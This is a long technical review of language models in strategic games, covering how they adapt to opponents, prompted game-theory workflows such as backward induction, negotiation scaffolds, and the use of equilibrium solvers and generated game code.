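A single habit could explain why the models did well against the win-stay program and lost to the lose-stay program. After a loss, many models changed to the move that their last one would have beaten, often more than 60% of the time. For example, a model with this habit that has just lost with scissors against rock will play paper next. The win-stay program will probably repeat rock and lose, but the lose-stay program will probably change to scissors and win again, and the same thing can happen in the next round. Zheng and colleagues found that this habit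 barely changed from one program to the other, so a good score against the win-stay program is weak evidence that a model had understood it.

People adapted more. Against the lose-stay program, they repeated a winning move over 20 percentage points more often, which is the right response. But they still fell far short of the best possible result. A player who knew either program's rule would win 80% and lose 10% of the rounds that follow a win or a loss, and would finish 50 rounds about 30 wins ahead.

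In the rock-paper-scissors experiment by Sohail and colleagues, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents of all three depths, while people showed clear adaptation only to the one that did not anticipate them. The researchers also used the players' choices to estimate their beliefs about their opponents. Among the players whose choices showed the deepest reasoning, GPT-5 had more accurate beliefs than people did about opponents of every depth.

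Adapting to an opponent may involve only a small part of a model's reasoning. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) translated a model's internal activity into words in 250 repeated games against five opponents. Five of seven groups of concepts appeared regardless of the opponent, and the two that varied concerned punishment and being exploited.

Language models are themselves easy to exploit in games that call for unpredictable play. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) tested eight models on the money request game, where each player receives the amount they request, plus a bonus of 20 if they request exactly one less than the other player. In equilibrium, players mix requests from 15 to 20 and earn 20 on average. The models usually settled on one or a few numbers, even at a higher temperature. A player who knows that a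 model always requests 19 can request 18 and receive 38.

### Forecasting a model's choices in advance

If an agent has no record of its opponent but knows, or can guess, which language model it is facing, tests of that model in other games might help. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, which Cuhel, Za and Panos presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. Its method used a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to predict its behaviour in other scenarios, with an average R² of 0.51, and up to 0.70.

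An R² of 1 means perfect forecasts, and 0 means forecasts no better than always predicting the average. At 0.51, the typical error is √0.49, or 70%, of the error from always predicting the average. If a model's cooperation rate typically varied by 20 percentage points between scenarios, the forecasts would be off by about 14 points, or about 11 in the best case. Forecasts this accurate are useful for choosing an opening strategy, but an agent should still revise them as the opponent plays.

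Cuhel and colleagues also found that models from different families reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be "rational", so an agent can't assume that an opponent told to be rational will compete harder.

Models that seemed to favour copies of themselves were responding to how likely the other player was to choose as they did. They cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If a player thinks that the other will make the same choice with probability *r*, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*r*, and defecting has *r* + 5(1 − *r*). Cooperating therefore looks better if *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Under standard game theory, this reasoning is wrong because one player's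 choice does not cause the other's, and defecting scores more whatever the other player does, but a forecaster still needs to know that models behave this way.

#### When the wording changes

Small changes in wording can make a forecast fail. In Zheng and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, some players were told that the game would last one round, and others that it would continue after each round with probability 0. Both wordings describe the same game, and people cooperated about equally often under each (10% and 9%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 37.5% of the time under the first wording and every time under the second, while DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated under either.

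The size of the payoffs matters too, although multiplying all of them by the same number shouldn't change a rational player's choice. In *More at Stake* (2026), when no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini did the reverse. The language of the prompt also affected cooperation. Calibration scenarios should therefore resemble the real situation in their stakes, wording and language.

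### Do models overrate human rationality?

Without a record of past play, a model has to rely on assumptions about its opponent. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli varied the description of the opponent in the guessing game. Against a human, five of the eight models usually reasoned two steps, two reasoned three steps, and DeepSeek-V3 reasoned four. Against another language model, five chose the equilibrium directly, and against themselves all eight did. Some models reasoned that a language model trained on human writing would probably think one step further than people do.

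People also adjust to their opponents. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* describes an experiment in which players chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates.

The models' assumptions about people were reasonable, though they sometimes overestimated how many steps ahead people reason. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) puts the most common human guesses at about 22 to 33 when the target is 2/3 of the average. In Nagel's first round, a two-step guess would have been close to the target, but a three-step guess of 15 or a four-step guess of 10 would have been too low.

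The guessing game is famous, though, so a model may simply remember how people play it. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and other models with a large dataset of people's decisions. The models predicted poorly because they overestimated how rational people are. People also tend to assume that others are rational, so a model's explanation of someone's behaviour can sound convincing and still be wrong.

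These were individual decisions rather than moves in a game, and the models are now two years old. In a negotiation, the same error would lead an agent to ask for too much. A rational buyer who values the folding bike at $80 would accept $65 rather than lose it, but a real buyer might walk away out of annoyance.

### Preparing for an unknown opponent

An agent can also prepare by imagining opponents. *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025, AAMAS) used the open model Llama 2 70B for this. When asked directly for a move, the model often chose badly. In Colonel Blotto, for example, two players divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. Of the 13 allocations the model favoured, 12 were easy to beat, and the two most common left two of the three battlefields empty.

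Kempinski and colleagues borrowed level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy from behavioural economics. Their program prompts the model for a move many times and treats the frequencies of its answers as a mixed strategy, called level 0. It then samples moves from that strategy, prompts the model to respond to each, and simulates games to find the responses that score best. These responses make up level 1, and the process repeats for higher levels.

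Kempinski and colleagues tried three versions. The first responds only to the latest level, as in level-k reasoning. The second responds to an even mixture of all earlier levels, as in fictitious play, a classic game-theory procedure. The third adds the model's most common response to a growing list of moves and responds to the equilibrium of the game restricted to that list. The table shows each version's exploitability, which is comparable only within each row. In the tennis coach game, two coaches each choose the order in which their four players compete.

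| | Latest level only | All earlier levels | Equilibrium of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Tennis coach | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| All-pay auction | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

Responding only to the latest level produced the highest payoffs of the three versions in Colonel Blotto, but also the most exploitable strategies. Its strategies repeated in a cycle of three, each beating the one before but often losing to earlier ones. A player would do very well by stopping at the right level but might do badly by stopping one level later. The other two versions changed more gradually and were usually safer.

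All three versions did at least as well as a plain prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt in Colonel Blotto, where the gains were largest. In the money request game, all three tied with both prompts, and in the all-pay auction none had a reliable advantage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they soon settled on defecting.

Kempinski and colleagues describe the strategies of unaided models as easily exploitable, but their measurements in Colonel Blotto only partly support this. The plain prompt had low exploitability there because its choices were close to random, so they were hard to target even though many were weak. Only the version that responded to all earlier levels clearly improved on the plain prompt in both payoff and exploitability.

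## Game-theory procedures written out as steps

A student can solve a small game by hand if they make a few comparisons in the right order. A prompt can list these steps for a language model, which then does the calculation itself. In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua and colleagues (2024) wrote such workflows for games where both players choose at once, games where they take turns, and a negotiation where neither side knows how much the other values the goods. They tested the workflows on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1.

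Most of the prompts described so far help a model predict what the other player will do. These workflows are meant to help it choose a reply, a step where models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral made mistakes even when their predictions were good.

### Looking for a match

When both players choose at the same time, the model works through three steps:

1. For each action Column could take, find Row's best response.
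2. For each action Row could take, find Column's best response.
3. Look for a pair of actions that are best responses to each other. Any such pair is a Nash equilibrium.

In the small games described earlier, this procedure finds one match in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two in the stag hunt and none in matching pennies. Finding the mixed-strategy equilibrium of matching pennies requires a separate calculation.

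The work grows with the size of the table. If each player has *n* actions, the model has to find 2*n* best responses and compare *n* payoffs for each. A game with two actions per player therefore requires four comparisons of two numbers, while one with five actions requires ten comparisons of five numbers. Each comparison is easy, but one misread cell can change the answer. Hua and colleagues found that unaided models deviated further from rational play as the tables got larger.

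Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026, still had this problem in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. It received payoff tables for unnamed zero-sum games and had to return both players' probabilities in a fixed format. Counting the best of four attempts, it came close to an equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. A program that always picked the action with the best worst-case payoff did so in 72%, 74% and 28%.

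Putting three solved games in the prompt made Qwen worse. Its success rate in the smallest games fell from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues suspect that Qwen copied the pattern of the solved games instead of working out the new one. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, the older Codex model got every answer right with worked examples, but those examples spelled out each comparison.

### Reasoning backward from the end

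When players take turns, the standard procedure is backward induction. This means working out what the player making the last decision would do, using that answer to settle the decision before it, and repeating this back to the first decision.

One game in Hua and colleagues' experiment is about two countries in a dispute. The first can leave things as they are or escalate. If it escalates, the second can back down or escalate too. If the second escalates, the first must choose between backing down and going to war.

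| What happens | First mover's payoff | Second mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The first mover stops at once | 0 | 0 |
| The first escalates, the second backs down | 1 | −2 |
| Both escalate, then the first backs down | −2 | 1 |
| Both escalate and go to war | −1 | −1 |

The calculation runs as follows:

1. At the last decision, the first mover prefers war (−1) to backing down (−2).
2. The second mover can foresee this. Backing down would cost it 2 and escalating would lead to war, which costs it 1, so it escalates.
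3. The first mover can foresee that as well. Escalating leads to −1 and stopping gives 0, so it should stop.

Backward induction also removes threats that a player would not carry out, a point that *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (2025) makes about equilibria in sequential games. Suppose the owner of the folding bike announces that she will refuse anything below $65, and the buyer, who values the bike at $80, may make one final offer. If the buyer believes her and offers $65, neither of them gains by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the owner would rather sell for any price above $40 than keep the bike, so she would accept $55 despite her threat. Backward induction starts with her reply, which shows that the buyer should offer only slightly more than $40. Game theorists call a set of strategies that is still an equilibrium from every point in the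 game onwards a subgame perfect equilibrium.

Models did not always follow the procedure through, even with it in the prompt. In Hua and colleagues' example, Claude 3 Opus had the backward-induction steps and still chose to escalate. This contradicts the procedure, because escalating earns the first mover more than 0 only if the second mover backs down, and step 2 has already ruled that out.

A player could also justify escalating by estimating how likely the second mover is to back down. If the second mover backs down with probability *p* and otherwise fights, escalating earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is more than 0 when *p* is above one half. But the player then needs some evidence that the opponent is timid or bad at the game, whereas backward induction assumes that the opponent will make its own best choice.

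Current models can also calculate the equilibrium correctly and then choose for other reasons. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models played a version of matching pennies in which one of Row's prizes is larger. Claude Haiku 5.5, playing as Column, stated its equilibrium mix correctly in 17 of 20 explanations. It chose Left in ten of the 20, to increase the players' joint earnings, and Right in the other ten, usually because Right has the larger weight in the equilibrium mix. The second reason is based on a misunderstanding of the mix, which protects a player only if the player's choices stay unpredictable.

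### Results in ten games

Hua and colleagues tested the first two workflows in five simultaneous and five sequential games. The simultaneous games included the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt, the Battle of the Sexes and a contest between two firms. In some runs the players could exchange messages for four rounds before choosing. The table shows how often those runs reached an equilibrium, averaged over the ten games.

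| | Without the workflow | With the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.83 | 0.88 |

With the workflow, Opus did as well as o1 did without it. o1 gained the least of the four models, and in the runs without any talk its score rose only from 0.78 to 0.81. It may already have worked through most of these steps before answering, which would explain the small gain.

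The averages don't show that in the escalation game, when the players could talk first, the workflow lowered the score of every model except o1. Talk does not change the payoffs, so the backward calculation should give the same answer before and after four rounds of messages. Perhaps the standard models gave too much weight to promises or threats, although a threat to escalate is only worth making if the other side will back down.

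Some of the improvement may have come from the extra writing the workflow requires rather than from game theory. The code published by Hua and colleagues can run the games with or without the workflow, but it has no control prompt that makes the model write as much about something else. A higher score also does not always leave the players better off, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma it means more mutual defection.

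#### Two equally good answers

In the Battle of the Sexes, models that used the workflow still scored low without communicating. A more careful calculation would not have helped, because the workflow correctly finds the game's two equilibria. With the payoffs given earlier, each player's best response is to go wherever the other goes, so the equilibria are for both players to go to football (10 for Row, 7 for Column) or for both to go to ballet (7 for Row, 10 for Column).

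In the stag hunt, an extra rule could settle which equilibrium to play, since both hunters are better off when both hunt stag. Here Row prefers one equilibrium and Column the other, and their payoffs total 17 in both. If each player picks its own favourite, Row goes to football, Column goes to ballet, and both get nothing. If each gives way to the other, they again end up in different places. The problem is worse when both players run on the same model, because if one insists on its favourite or gives way, the other probably does the same.

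The game has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, but it is a poor one. Let *p* be the probability that Row picks football. Column is indifferent when 7*p* = 10(1 − *p*), so *p* = 10/17. The same sum for Row gives a probability of 7/17 that Column picks football. The two then end up in the same place with probability

(10/17 × 7/17) + (7/17 × 10/17) = 140/289, or about 48%

and each earns 70/17, about 4.1 points on average. That is less than the 7 points a player gets by giving way to the other's favourite.

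What the players need is something outside the payoff table that both of them can see. A convention would do, such as always choosing the option listed first, as long as both lists have the same order. So would a single message. If Row says "I'm going to football" and Column believes it, Column's best response is to go too, and Row then has no reason to do anything else. (What talk does to cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma is a more complicated matter.)

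### Dividing goods when values are private

The third workflow is for Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game in which two players divide a small pool of items. Each player's values for the items are private and add up to 10 for the whole pool. If the players fail to agree, both get nothing.

A pool holds one book, one hat and three balls, and an agent values the book at 1, the hat at 3 and each ball at 2, for a total of 10. The agent knows that the other side's values for the pool also add up to 10, which leaves 26 possible valuations in whole numbers. If the other side values each ball at 0, the book and the hat must add up to 10, which can happen in 11 ways. If each ball is worth 1, they must add up to 7, which can happen in 8 ways. There are 5 ways if each ball is worth 2, and 2 ways if each is worth 3.

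#### Which division to offer

In this workflow, the agent looks for an envy-free division, meaning one where neither side would rather have the other's share. It can check this exactly for itself, but has to rely on its beliefs about the 26 valuations to check it for the other side. Among the divisions that seem acceptable to both, it tries to get a good one for itself.

These aims conflict. Suppose all 26 valuations are equally likely at first. If the agent offers only the book, it keeps the hat and the balls, which it values at 9. The division is envy-free for the other side only if that side values the book at 5 or more, which is true in 9 of the 26 cases. If the agent offers the book and the hat, it keeps the three balls, which it values at 6, and the division is envy-free for the other side in 19 cases. Multiplying each gain by the chance that the division is envy-free gives 9 × 9/26,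 or about 3.1, for the first offer and 6 × 19/26, or about 4.4, for the second. Opening with only the book would therefore be a mistake here, unless the agent could learn a lot from a refusal.

#### What a refusal reveals

After a refusal, the agent revises its beliefs. With the settings Hua and colleagues used, a refusal counts only against valuations under which the other side would have accepted the offer, so learning can be slow. If the agent in the example offers the book alone and the other side refuses, the update rules out only one of the 26 valuations, in which the book is worth all 10 points. The other 25 all predict a refusal, so the update does not distinguish between them, and the probability of each rises only from 1/26 to 1/25.

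The agent would learn much faster if it assumed that the opponent accepts every envy-free offer. The same refusal would then rule out all nine valuations in which the book is worth 5 or more. But this assumption would also make the agent easier to mislead, and it would be wrong about any opponent that holds out for more than a fair share.

Other bargaining agents use the other side's responses differently. A conventional program in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) discards every valuation that a refusal contradicts. The price-negotiating agent in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) ignores counteroffers and revises its estimate of the other side's limit only after an outright rejection, which it treats as a firm bound. This is cautious, but it wastes information. In the bike sale, the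 buyer's $55 counteroffer was the seller's best clue to how much the buyer needed a bike.

#### When both sides use it

When both sides followed the workflow, they always reached an agreement. For Claude 3 Opus, the two players' combined value averaged 12.31 points out of a possible 12.48, compared with 5.70 without the workflow.

The combined value can exceed 10 because the players value the items differently. If the other side in the example values the book at 8, the hat at 2 and the balls at 0, it can take the book while the agent keeps the rest, for a total of 8 + 9 = 17. The workflow searches for shares that suit both sides, which leads to such trades. Part of the improvement probably comes just from reaching agreement more often, which would raise the average considerably because a failed negotiation adds nothing to the total.

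Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is vulnerable to deception, because it treats a refusal as honest evidence of what the other side wants. A player who values the book at 8 could refuse an offer of the book alone, even though it would be happy with that, so that the agent concludes it must offer the hat as well. Two agents that both follow the workflow never do this to each other, so the near-perfect result for Opus is weak evidence of how the method would fare in a market. In the same experiments, Hua and colleagues also tested whether the workflow still helps an agent when the other side doesn't use it.

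### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these experiments with models from 2025 or 2026. But several researchers have tested related scaffolds, and their results depend heavily on the model.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) provides the closest test of sequential reasoning. It uses a classic model of competition in which two firms first choose where to locate along a street and then set their prices. To solve it, a firm has to work out what prices would follow from each pair of locations before choosing its own. If the cost of travelling rises with the square of the distance, the firms do best at opposite ends of the street, rather than in the middle as one might expect, because close neighbours would end up in a price war.

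Singh gave eight questions about such markets to GPT-4.1-mini, a standard model, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 0 to 10. One scaffold had the model state a framework and commit to it before solving the problem. Another had three phases, in which the model stated the principles, made predictions, and then decided. The table shows the average change in score from each scaffold, and the scores on the question about keeping a new competitor out of the market, which most directly required backward induction.

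| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a framework, average change | +0.21 | −0.63 |
| Three phases, average change | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| Market entry question, no scaffold | 2.53 | 4.61 |
| Market entry question, commit to a framework | 3.07 | 3.38 |
| Market entry question, three phases | 2.40 | 5.00 |

The scaffold that raised one model's scores lowered the other's. The difference between the two models is statistically significant for both scaffolds, but the gains are small, and each score on the market entry question is an average of only nine answers. The results show that a scaffold tuned on a standard model can make a reasoning model worse. They don't show that a full procedure would do the same, because neither scaffold spelled out the calculation as Hua and colleagues' workflow does.

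Singh also found a mistake similar to the one Opus made. On three questions about inferring hidden facts from market data, GPT-4.1-mini often named the right strategy but applied it correctly in only one of 135 answers. No scaffold fixed this for GPT-4.1-mini, but the three phases did for GPT-5-mini.

In *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) split a two-player guessing game into two steps. The model first wrote down what it expected the opponent to guess, then chose its own number. Using two steps instead of one did not significantly change how closely Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's average depth of reasoning. But matching people is a doubtful measure of strategic skill in this game, because only 12% of the students and 38% of the experts in the human data chose 0, the guess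 that can never lose.

#### Negotiation

In negotiation, the evidence from newer models is mixed. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) added two modules to language models, one that tracks what the other side seems to want and one that plans goals and tactics for each round. Two copies of the same model then negotiated a job offer with several terms, 20 times per model. With the modules, the combined gain as a share of the largest possible rose from 0.80 to 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.85 to 0.96 for Grok 3. Business students who negotiated with each other averaged 0.87. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 showed no detectable improvement, though GPT-5 had little room to improve because it already scored 0.96 without the modules.

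A simpler procedure did not help in a harder negotiation. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the open model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car deal, from price to colour. In some runs, each agent had to write down before every offer what it would give up, what it wanted in return, and the resulting package. This brought the deals no closer to efficiency, the point at which neither side can gain without the other losing. When both agents knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

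That rise may be chance, since failure rates also differed between two sets of 100 negotiations that the paper ran under identical conditions, with no template and no information about the other side. In one set 13% of the talks failed, and in the other 5%. The lack of any gain in efficiency is a firmer result. The template made the agents phrase their offers as trades, but left them to work out which trades were worth making. They were poor at this even when well informed. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the seller's average result fell from 0.45 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. Hua and colleagues' workflow, by contrast, includes instructions for comparing one division with another.

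A 100% agreement rate is also less impressive with newer models than it was in 2024. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), agents bargained either in free conversation or under a fixed protocol for making and answering offers. With the protocol, both models tested reached agreement in all 30 negotiations. But they already agreed about 97% and 93% of the time in free conversation, so the protocol added only one or two agreements per 30 negotiations. An earlier count showed a much larger benefit because the software made errors in detecting agreements. When the task was to divide goods fairly among three parties, only 4.2% of attempts succeeded.

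Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy because a player's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. Bidding above that value can only add wins that cost more than the item is worth to the player, and bidding below it can only lose profitable wins. One model bid exactly its true value in all 30 auctions. The other bid close to its true value but matched it exactly only once.

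Written-out procedures may not help the strongest models of 2026 much in small games, since these models already play at about equilibrium level without them. In Shadarevian and colleagues' experiments, letting a model think longer raised its winnings in all four model families tested, but the gain was statistically significant in only one.

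## Handing the calculation to an equilibrium solver

Claude 3 Opus escalated a dispute it should have left alone, even though its prompt contained the steps of backward induction. A solver would not skip one of those steps, but it needs a formal description of the game, and it can't read an email or write a counter-offer. Researchers therefore have a language model turn the situation into a formal game, which the solver uses to compute a strategy. The language model then puts the recommended move into words.

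The best-known early system to join planning with dialogue is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves together. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* that an external strategic reasoning engine guided Cicero's language model. The engine predicted the other players' moves and planned Cicero's own, and the language model wrote messages to fit that plan. Cicero reached human-level play, but its engine worked only for Diplomacy.

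### Turning a conversation into a game

In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) set out to apply solvers to conversations in general. A solver needs a finite list of moves, but a negotiator can write almost anything, so they treated the instructions given to a language model as the moves. In a game about trading fruit, for example, each move is an instruction to write the next message in a calm, assertive or submissive tone, or in any tone.

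The rest of the formal game follows from this choice:

- The players are two agents running on PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. Each agent knows its own private information, its own past instructions and all the messages so far.
- The same instruction can produce many different messages, so the game treats the wording as a chance event, like the deal of a card.
- The conversation ends after a set number of messages, or when a language model judges that the two sides have finished. A language model then reads the conversation and works out each player's payoff.

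Gemp and colleagues tried three kinds of conversation.

| | Possible instructions | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argue from logic, from authority or from emotion | 1 or 0, as a model judges the argument |
| Meeting scheduling | Propose a particular day of the week | The player's private value for the agreed day, or 0 without a deal |
| Fruit trading | Use a particular tone | The change in the value of the player's basket |

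The possible instructions, messages and endings form a tree that grows quickly. With four tones and one sampled message for each, a conversation of four messages has 4⁴ = 256 endings. The language model has to write 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 messages and score 256 conversations before the solver can start. Gemp and colleagues list this amount of computation among the method's main limitations.

### How the solver finds a strategy

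Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for poker, plays the game against itself over many rounds. An action's regret is how much more it would have earned than the player's current mix of actions. After each round, CFR adds each action's regret to its running total. It then sets the next round's probabilities in proportion to these totals, counting negative totals as zero.

Suppose an agent is choosing the tone of its opening message in a fruit trade, and starts by giving each tone equal probability. The payoffs in this table are invented.

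| | Calm | Assertive | Submissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in round 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Payoff in round 1 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Regret (the mix earned 2) | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff in round 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Regret (the mix earned 1) | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Total regret | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Probability in round 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The payoffs change in round 2 because the other side has updated its strategy too. For decisions later in the conversation, the solver also multiplies each regret by the probability that chance and the other side's choices would lead to that point. It leaves out the probability of the agent's own earlier choices, as if the agent had been trying to reach that point, which is why the regret is called counterfactual.

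The solver returns each player's average strategy over all the rounds rather than the last round's strategy, because the probabilities can keep swinging from one action to another. In two-player zero-sum games, the averages approach a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee is weaker when both sides can gain, as in the meeting game. In such games, the record of both players' choices approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which neither player would have done better by committing to one fixed choice from the start. The two average strategies may not be best responses to each other, so researchers have to check whether they are.

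#### Adding new instructions

CFR can only choose from the instructions on the list. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) make the list longer. The method plays every strategy on the list against every other, finds an equilibrium mix σ of the resulting payoff table, and then looks for the strategy π that does best against that mix:

π = the strategy with the highest average of u(π, π′), with π′ drawn from σ

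where u is the payoff. If the new strategy beats the mix, it joins the list and the process repeats.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the list starts with only rock, the best response is paper. Once paper is added, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No move beats that mix, so the process stops. The third version of Kempinski and colleagues' program, which responded to the equilibrium of a growing list of moves, belongs to the same family of methods.

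A conversation has no complete list of possible instructions to search, so Gemp and colleagues sampled new ones at random, tested them against the current mix and kept the best. In the fruit trade, the first equilibrium favoured "submissive", and the search then added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". Even when such a search finds nothing better, a better instruction may exist among those it didn't sample.

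### What following the solver was worth

Gemp and colleagues generated 200 games in each domain. The first column shows the effect of one agent switching to the CFR strategy when both start without guidance. The second shows what agents could still gain by deviating from the CFR strategy when both already follow it.

| | Gain from following the solver | Remaining gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|
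| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Meeting scheduling | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Fruit trading | 0.038 | 0.009 |

A debate is scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so a gain of 0.106 means about 11 more wins per 100 debates. In all three domains, a player gained roughly four times as much by following the solver as it could then gain by abandoning it.

These results hold only inside the formal game, where an agent can deviate only by picking another instruction from the same list and having the same language model carry it out. A human negotiator could write something that is not in the game tree, so the low figures in the second column do not show that the agents would be hard to exploit in practice.

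The payoffs are also uncertain, since a language model calculated them. Gemp and colleagues tested the scoring on made-up conversations whose correct payoffs they knew. The larger PaLM 2 model, which they used for the main experiments, was off by an average of 7% of the payoff range in meeting scheduling and 6% in fruit trading. It got the sign wrong in 12% of scheduling cases and 2% of trading cases. Random errors partly cancel over 200 games, but a solver picks the instructions with the highest scores, so it tends to pick those whose scores are too high. The same scores then determine the measured gain. Debate has no correct payoff to check against, so the solver may simply have found the style of argument the judge prefers.

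The language model also did not reliably follow its instructions. In debate, a model that read only the finished message recognised the instruction behind 75 of 100 messages. The smaller PaLM 2 model wrote those messages, whereas the table shows results for the larger one.

| | Recognised | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 47% | 33% |
| Fruit trading | 43% | 33% |
| Meeting scheduling | 26% | 14% |

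Told to propose Wednesday, the model once wrote that it couldn't meet on Wednesday because it would be out of the office. The submissive tone, which the solver had favoured in the fruit example, was recognisable in only 17% of messages. Some of these failures may be the reader's mistakes. The failures don't cancel the measured gains, because the tree contains the messages that the model actually wrote, but they make it doubtful that the gains came from the tones. The solver may have picked out individual messages that happened to score well, which would not help in the next negotiation.

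To test whether the advice carried over to new games, Gemp and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate the solver's choices, then let players choose between an agent guided by the network and an unguided one. In equilibrium, players choose the guided agent about 76% of the time in new fruit trades but only 44% of the time in new meeting negotiations, so the advice did not carry over to the meetings. The researchers suspect that the network's encoding of the conversation held little information about which day was best.

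### Translating rules into a formal game

Gemp and colleagues designed their games by hand. A fully automatic system would also need the language model to write the formal description. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) used OpenAI models to turn written descriptions of games into game trees for Gambit, a standard program for computing equilibria.

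Hidden information caused most of the errors. One player has to move first in a game tree, even if the players choose at the same time. The description must therefore group the decision points that the second player can't tell apart into what game theorists call an information set. If the model puts Row first in a tree for matching pennies and fails to group Column's two decision points, the tree describes a game in which Column sees Row's coin before choosing. The solver's output will be that Column wins every round, which is correct for that tree.

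Deng and colleagues therefore split the translation into two stages. The model first works out which points a player can't tell apart, then writes the whole tree. If its code fails to run, it gets the error message and tries again. The researchers tested this on 18 games, with five attempts at each, and checked every tree by hand. When every player could see all earlier moves, GPT-4o was right in all 35 attempts. In the 11 games with hidden information, it was right in 40 of 55 attempts with the first stage and 9 without it. The largest game, a three-card version of poker called Kuhn poker, has only 25 decision points, and GPT-4o got it right in two of five attempts.

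Simple games were much easier. Given 112 descriptions, nearly all of games with two options per player, GPT-4o produced a correct version of 102 on the first attempt and of the other ten on the second. But a person judged whether each attempt was correct, and someone who relies on the system to understand an unfamiliar situation may not be able to do that.

#### Rules as code

Writing out every branch is impractical for larger games. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the rules as a Python program that lists the legal moves in any position and computes the result of each. They gave the model the written rules and recordings of five games. Whenever the program's output didn't match the recordings, the model received the error and revised the code.

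A Monte Carlo tree search program then used the code to play. It simulates many continuations from the current position and spends more simulations on moves that have done well so far. In games with hidden cards, the program also needs guesses about those cards, so Gemini wrote a second function that produces guesses consistent with what the player has seen. The table shows how often the finished code was correct on new games.

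| | Effects of moves | Guesses about hidden information | Model calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Quadranto (new game) | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Hand of War (new game) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

The code for gin rummy, which has a scoring phase with many steps, was still wrong when the budget of 500 calls ran out. Gemini wrote accurate code every time for the five games without hidden information, and the search program played about as well with that code as with the true rules.

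The search program beat or matched unaided Gemini 2.5 Pro in all ten games except Hand of War. Its gin rummy result is less impressive because unaided Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move in time.

The error rate is much higher when the model has no chance to revise. Serapio and colleagues gave GPT-4o a single attempt per program and tested 25 programs for each of seven games. The programs passed 98.4% of the basic checks, such as whether the code compiled, but only 33.8% of the rule tests and 14.0% of the hidden-information tests. GPT-4o is also an older model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so revision may not explain the whole difference. A language model wrote the rule tests, and some of them may be wrong.

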